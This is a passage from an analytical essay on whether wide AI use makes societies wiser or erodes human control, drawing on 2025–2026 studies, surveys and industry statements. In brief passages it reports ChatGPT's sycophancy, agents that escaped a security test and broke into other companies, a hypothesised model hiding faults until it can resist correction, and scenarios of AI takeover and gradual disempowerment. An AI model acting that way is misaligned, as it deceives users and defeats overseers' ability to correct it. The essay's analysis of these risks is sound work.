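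The study had only 52 participants, and some comparisons within it involve just a few people. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, and the four who delegated everything averaged 39 per cent. The highest average, 86 per cent, came from two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. These results suggest a better way to use an assistant, but the groups are too small to establish one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* emphasises in its abstract that beginners need coding skills to supervise AI. This matters more if people already review a smaller share of the code, as He and colleagues found at the software company they studied.

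*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except for the most committed, who were on the rosters of elite competitions. Those competitions forbid AI, so their entrants have a reason to keep their own skills. But this was not an experiment, and people who were already improving slowly may have turned to AI.

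*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that AI reliably improves people's work while they use it, but that its effects on what they can do afterwards range from clearly negative to clearly positive. It tentatively suggests that the result depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. This is consistent with a 2025 trial that Liu and colleagues cite, in which GPT-4 harmed high-school students' later unaided mathematics, but a version that tutored them step by step did less harm.

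### From individuals to societies

Even if AI improved every user's judgement, a society might not become wiser. Groups often make good forecasts because their members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose that each of *n* people has an average squared error of *v*, and that any two people's errors correlate at *r*. The squared error of their average forecast is

group error = *v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

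In an invented example, 100 people have *v* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, so the group's error is about 0.11. They then all use the same assistant, which cuts each person's error by a quarter, roughly the gain in the trial with 991 people, but also makes their mistakes more alike, raising *r* to 0.3. The group's error more than doubles, to 0.23, although every member has improved. The group's error falls only if *r* stays below about 0.14.

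Nobody has measured how much a shared assistant raises this correlation in real institutions, but experiments with AI forecasters suggest the same danger. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that forecasts improved when three different frontier models reviewed one another's work, but not when the models were identical. A ministry, its auditors and the newspapers that report on it would therefore get more from AI if they did not all rely on the same model.

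The trials also recruit people who have agreed to take part, usually for pay. Outside a trial, a committed believer in a conspiracy theory has little reason to seek out a chatbot that will argue against it. If one believer in ten did so and the effect were 7 points, average belief among believers would fall by 0.7 points. Those who did might also be easier to convince. In the four experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracies, AI changed people's beliefs more if they already trusted AI, and less if they used it often.

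Decision-makers have been slow to adopt the new forecasting tools. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder who says hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers, because they can act fast when they expect a profit. One of the start-ups has also worked for the British government. *Telling the Future* suggests that the real difficulty may be working out how to use accurate forecasts. A trader who learns that an event is 70 per cent likely can compare that number with a price, but a minister has to weigh it against laws, budgets and voters, and may not want a record of having ignored it. Forethought recognises that the obstacle is often not the AI, and recommends building trusted brands and preparing important institutions in advance.

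Commercial incentives will favour some of these gains over others. A hedge fund that buys overconfident forecasts loses money and changes supplier, and physicians who use OpenEvidence can look up its sources. But someone who asks for comfort after a quarrel rewards the flattering answer. In 2025, users' ratings helped to make OpenAI's ChatGPT sycophantic. An employer with a deadline may also see no benefit in an assistant that makes junior staff work things out for themselves. Developers do offer learning modes, but customers have to choose them. GPT-5.2 shows that a company can sell a model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories, though competitors don't have to follow its example.

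Nielsen's point that markets neglect distant and diffuse harms also applies to advice about existential risk. A government that took bad advice about a dangerous model might not learn it was bad for years, and most of the people harmed would live in other countries.

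## Observation and surveys: does wide use teach a society about AI?

The trials of AI and judgement lasted minutes or weeks, and none followed a profession or a legislature as it got used to AI. Supporters of early release expect the most important learning to happen on that larger scale. They favour releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and the public can learn from each one, an approach called iterative deployment. If they are right, the insurer's purchase has a safety benefit, because its staff find out what the model gets wrong, its managers write rules for using it, and its regulator hears the first complaints before anybody depends on a much stronger system.

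### The case for gradual release

OpenAI made this argument in *Our approach to AI safety*, published in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The company wrote that society needs time to adjust to increasingly capable AI, and that firsthand experience of the tools had helped bring people into the debate about them. By 2025, learning from deployment was one of its stated principles. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI treats safety as a science that requires learning from real use, because nobody can predict every problem from theory.

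Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the 2025 statement makes the company inclined to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had described its cautious, staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as a product of older thinking, but Brundage, who had worked on that release, considered it a good example of iterative deployment.

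Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had planned to sell nothing until it built superintelligence, but in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He thought people needed to see very powerful AI because even those who work on it find it hard to imagine. He predicted that once AI feels powerful, companies will become much more cautious, and governments and the public will want to act.

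*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a reason to expect that society will have time to learn. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to spread. Narayanan's slides on the essay distinguish inventing a method, building products on it, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and then change how they live and work. For example, a language model is an invention, a code editor that uses it is a product, and diffusion begins when individuals make simple apps with the editor. The essay's policy section recommends treating reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, and resilience, the ability to absorb shocks, as the main defence against catastrophe. Gradual spread could help with both by producing evidence of what goes wrong and giving institutions practice in dealing with it.

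Wide use can teach a society about AI's faults only if a fault appears before it can do great harm and somebody notices it. This happened in 2025, when ChatGPT became overly flattering and users complained within days. But Christiano worried about a model that would behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, and its users would see no fault before then.

### What people use AI for

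What people can learn from using AI depends on what they use it for. In September 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, published a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which they sorted with software so that no person had to read them. People sought practical guidance, information or help with writing in nearly 80 per cent of the conversations. Only about 4 per cent of messages concerned programming, and by June 2025, 73 per cent were unrelated to work. People wanted information or advice in 49 per cent of messages, and wanted the chatbot to produce something, such as a draft, in 40 per cent.

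Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports similar findings from a survey of 5,119 adults in February. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42 per cent, while 20 per cent had used chatbots for medical advice and 10 per cent for emotional support. About a quarter of adults used a chatbot daily, and about half didn't use one at all.

Everyday use may teach people that chatbots make things up, but it teaches them little about agents that work unattended for days, which are closer to what worries safety researchers.

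Anthropic's logs show more directly how much work people hand over to AI. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, separates conversations in which Claude does a task outright from those in which the user works on it with Claude. The share in which users just gave an instruction and took the result rose from 27 per cent around the end of 2024 to 39 per cent in August 2025. Claude did the task outright in about 49 per cent of conversations that August, falling to 45 per cent by November. Among businesses that had connected their own software to Claude, the share was 77 per cent.

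In January 2026 researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto reported using Claude to search about 1.5 million conversations for signs that people were handing over their own judgement rather than just a task. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality in about one conversation in 1,300, and a severe risk that the user would act against their own values in about one in 6,000, for example by sending a partner a message exactly as Claude had written it. These rates are low, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, one in 6,000 would be nearly 17,000 conversations daily. Milder cases were far more common, and users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others.

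People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval for each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have learned when an agent needs watching, or they may have stopped reading most of what it does. We can't tell which from the logs, because they record what users type but not what they check or do afterwards. The companies also decide which results to publish.

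### Does using AI change what people think of it?

Americans are using AI more and worrying about it more. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51 per cent of respondents said they used it to research topics, up from 37 per cent a year earlier (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026). Over the same year, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

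The share of Americans who use AI is uncertain. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, whereas Pew found three months earlier that only 49 per cent used chatbots at all. Pew's figure for 2024 was 33 per cent, but Pew has since changed the question (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the rise is approximate.

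The timing gives some reason to doubt that personal use caused the worry. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came by 2023, when only 18 per cent of adults had used ChatGPT. By 2026, 44 per cent of adults had used it, but concern among the older groups had risen little further. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising along with use, and reached 55 per cent.

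None of these figures separates users from non-users, but the Quinnipiac results limit how much the two groups can differ. In that survey, 27 per cent of respondents had never used AI, and 55 per cent expected it to do more harm than good in their lives. Even if every non-user was among that 55 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent of respondents were users. At least 38 per cent of users therefore expected more harm than good.

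*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) finds that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* notes that they also report more familiarity with it. Experience seems to have made them pessimistic, though the pessimists may not be the ones who use AI most. Young people also have more reason to worry about starting a career, and 81 per cent of Generation Z expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

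Even a direct comparison of users with non-users would not show how using AI affects people's opinions of it, because their opinions may affect whether they use it. Of the adults who don't use chatbots, 60 per cent told Pew they were not interested, according to The Next Web. Suppose 50 of 100 people like AI and 50 dislike it, and that 40 of those who like it use it, but only 10 of those who dislike it do. Then 80 per cent of users like AI and only 20 per cent of non-users do, although using it has changed nobody's mind. Following the same people as they start using AI would be more informative, and giving free subscriptions to a random half of a group would be better still.

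Politics also affects opinion. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A difference in chatbot use probably doesn't explain much of that gap.

The surveys suggest that people learn something about themselves by using AI. Rainie and Anderson found that 51 per cent of users felt lazy at least some of the time when using it, 39 per cent thought they were becoming too dependent on it for answers, and 22 per cent had felt manipulated. Many also said it had helped them learn or create something better. But in the Quinnipiac polls, the share of people who doubted AI's accuracy stayed at 76 per cent over a year in which use grew.

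Much of the concern is about jobs and privacy. In Pew's surveys, 71 per cent expected fewer jobs, and the same share expected their personal information to be less secure. Most relevant to frontier development is Pew's February survey, in which 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. This was months before the industry's own calls to slow down.

### What led to the calls of 2026

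On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers included senior executives. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development in case this becomes necessary, but they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints the full letter, which does not mention everyday use. Its two main reasons are that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages each of them from slowing down alone.

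The table lists the main events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covers them up to July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it was based on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades | Testing before release |
| 4 June | Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause | Its own staff's use of Claude to write code |
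| 20 July | OpenAI reported that it had suspended access to a model built for long tasks | Limited use inside the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into at least two other companies | A security test |
| 28 July | Employees published "Pacing the Frontier" | Expectations about automated AI research |
| 12 September | Amodei called for slower progress | Faster AI research and the July security test |

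All of this evidence came from inside the companies. Ordinary customers could not have supplied it because they had no access to the models in question or the research.

OpenAI nevertheless sees its experience as support for iterative deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is a good argument for trying a model on a small scale before releasing it widely. But a small group inside the company found the failures, so their discovery is not evidence that a billion users would have learned the same thing.

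The security test had more effect on OpenAI's leaders. According to Axios, Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He also said the company might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

Amodei changed his position on slowing AI development during the year. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubted whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would give humanity. But Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that he then thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because authoritarian states would carry on. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons to slow down anyway. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July test had shown a group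 of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

He also says a pause would have made little sense to him in 2023, because the models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This supports the view that safety research needs capable models, but a company can study a model without selling it.

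Everyday use did add some evidence. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, Anderson Morris writes that two days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic published a report on people who had used Claude for weapons development, surveillance and fraud. Amodei mentions misuse among AI's risks, but it isn't one of his two reasons for urging a slowdown. Pressure from staff may have mattered more. Two of the company's researchers had recently left with public warnings, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

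Some critics suspect commercial motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions a reading of Amodei's essay as marketing before the company sold shares. Commercial motives might explain some of what executives say, but they don't explain well why 1,224 employees at competing companies signed the same letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter as too mild, comparing it to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and announce that the bridge could greatly improve people's commutes.

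The July test cannot be the whole cause either, since Anthropic's call came almost seven weeks before it. The June proposal, the letter and the essay all discuss AI's growing role in AI research. Staff learned about this partly by using coding agents every day. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes had thought slowing down was pointless until he saw how much agents helped the best safety researchers he knew. So people did learn from using AI, but mostly those who worked at or near the frontier.

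The best-known earlier call was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, but no company paused. The public release seems to have prompted outsiders to act without persuading the companies.

State laws have more varied origins. Two California laws took effect in January 2026, months before the summer's incidents. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and legislators passed it after parents reported that teenagers had died by suicide following long conversations with chatbots. Everyday use prompted this law, but only after people had died, so legislators did not learn from it while the stakes were low. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It addresses catastrophes that have not happened, and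 it followed a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, a journal of reviews, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, so one can accept it and still support a law like SB 243.

Nearly two years passed between the introduction of the vetoed bill and the date SB 53 took effect. At their usual pace, the best reasoning models would gain about 27 points on Epoch's index in that time, which is more than the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. Political institutions may therefore learn in small steps and still fall further behind AI. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

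### How wide use could weaken control

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described how people could lose control without a sudden takeover, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Governments, markets and culture serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can prosper while serving people less well. Each step may be useful and popular. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could permanently lose their influence, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

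Suppose the insurer lets AI write its letters, then recommend how to settle claims, then settle small ones, and then settle nearly all of them. Its competitors do the same and cut their prices, so an insurer that kept its claims staff would lose customers. After ten years, few people know how to judge a claim. If the managers then dislike how the system treats policyholders, they have nobody to replace it with. The effects also spread to other institutions. For example, a government that collects less of its revenue from taxes on wages has less reason to listen to workers.

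Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have good reason to keep control, because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, and that regulators can require human oversight where markets do not reward it. This is persuasive for the systems of 2026, which still make plenty of mistakes. It is less reassuring in the long run, because companies have less reason to keep people in charge as AI becomes more reliable, and that is when Kulveit and his co-authors expect most of the loss to occur.

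Experiments suggest that some users lose skill or persistence when AI does the thinking, and many people in Rainie and Anderson's survey have noticed themselves becoming dependent on it. Noticing this could be the start of a correction, but the dependence can still grow if pressure from employers and competitors keeps people from working more slowly.

Nielsen is more worried that AI's early benefits will falsely reassure people. Societies mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they arise. For every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol, he says there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame. He expects this approach to work well for AI in the short term, which will make people who warned of disaster look wrong, even if their warnings were about later systems.

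To see how much reassurance a period without accidents should give, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI is safe, a 25 per cent chance that it will cause a catastrophe without warning, and a 25 per cent chance that it is dangerous but will cause small accidents first. In the last case, the chance of a small accident is 50 per cent each year.

| | At the start | After four years without an accident |
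|---|---|---|
| AI is safe | 50% | 65% |
| Dangerous, no warning | 25% | 33% |
| Dangerous, small accidents first | 25% | 2% |

The overall chance that AI is dangerous falls from 50 to 35 per cent, so people are right to feel somewhat safer. But nearly all the remaining danger would come without warning, and preparing for small accidents would do little to reduce it.

Nielsen's historical example is Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. His long experience with ordinary explosives had misled him. Nielsen also gives an example of people who learned about a technology's danger without using it. Some scientists had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of them publicly gave up the work before anyone had built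 such bacteria, because they concluded that the bacteria could cause mass extinction.

Events so far do not fit the simplest version of Nielsen's prediction. Public worry has grown along with the benefits, and the incidents of 2026 served as warnings before any catastrophe. His argument could still hold for dangers that appear only at higher levels of capability.

The industry's wealth is another obstacle. About 40 per cent of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a slowdown could reduce the savings of people who have never used a chatbot. Amodei called this a trap in his January essay, and Quartz identifies it as the trillions of dollars at stake. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. President Trump signed an order that December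 to stop states from making their own AI rules, and the White House later asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome. When Amodei called for slower progress, Trump refused, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Voters surveyed for Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) thought AI companies had too much influence on lawmakers. They wanted lawmakers to rein in AI but trusted neither party to do it, so it is unclear how their concern would change an election.

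A successful company can also use its position to promote caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic’s safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practices. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to improve safety, and that its safety standards are far too low to justify this.

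### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect AI use to spread and accidents to happen. They disagree about what follows.

| | If wide use teaches society | If wide use weakens control |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Mild versions appear in ordinary use before serious ones | Serious faults appear first in unreleased models, or give no warning |
| Delegation | People take decisions back after AI makes mistakes | People hand over more even when they regret it |
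| Laws | Rules tighten as legislators gain experience | Rules weaken as more jobs and savings depend on AI |
| Public concern | Concern leads to policy | Concern fades, or has little effect on policy |

The faults that alarmed the industry in 2026 mostly appeared in unreleased models, which is a reason not to rely on the public to find them. The evidence on delegation is less clear. In Anthropic's logs, the share of tasks that people hand over entirely to AI rose and then fell, but people may have been trying different tasks rather than taking old ones back. Tracking particular decisions, such as insurance claims, would better show whether companies return them to people after costly errors.

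Laws may provide an earlier test. Three-quarters of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll say the government does too little to regulate AI. If Congress still overrides the state rules without comparable replacements, it will be hard to argue that wide use has taught the political system to respond. If stricter national rules pass despite the industry's wealth, gradual disempowerment will look less likely, at least while politicians still depend on voters.
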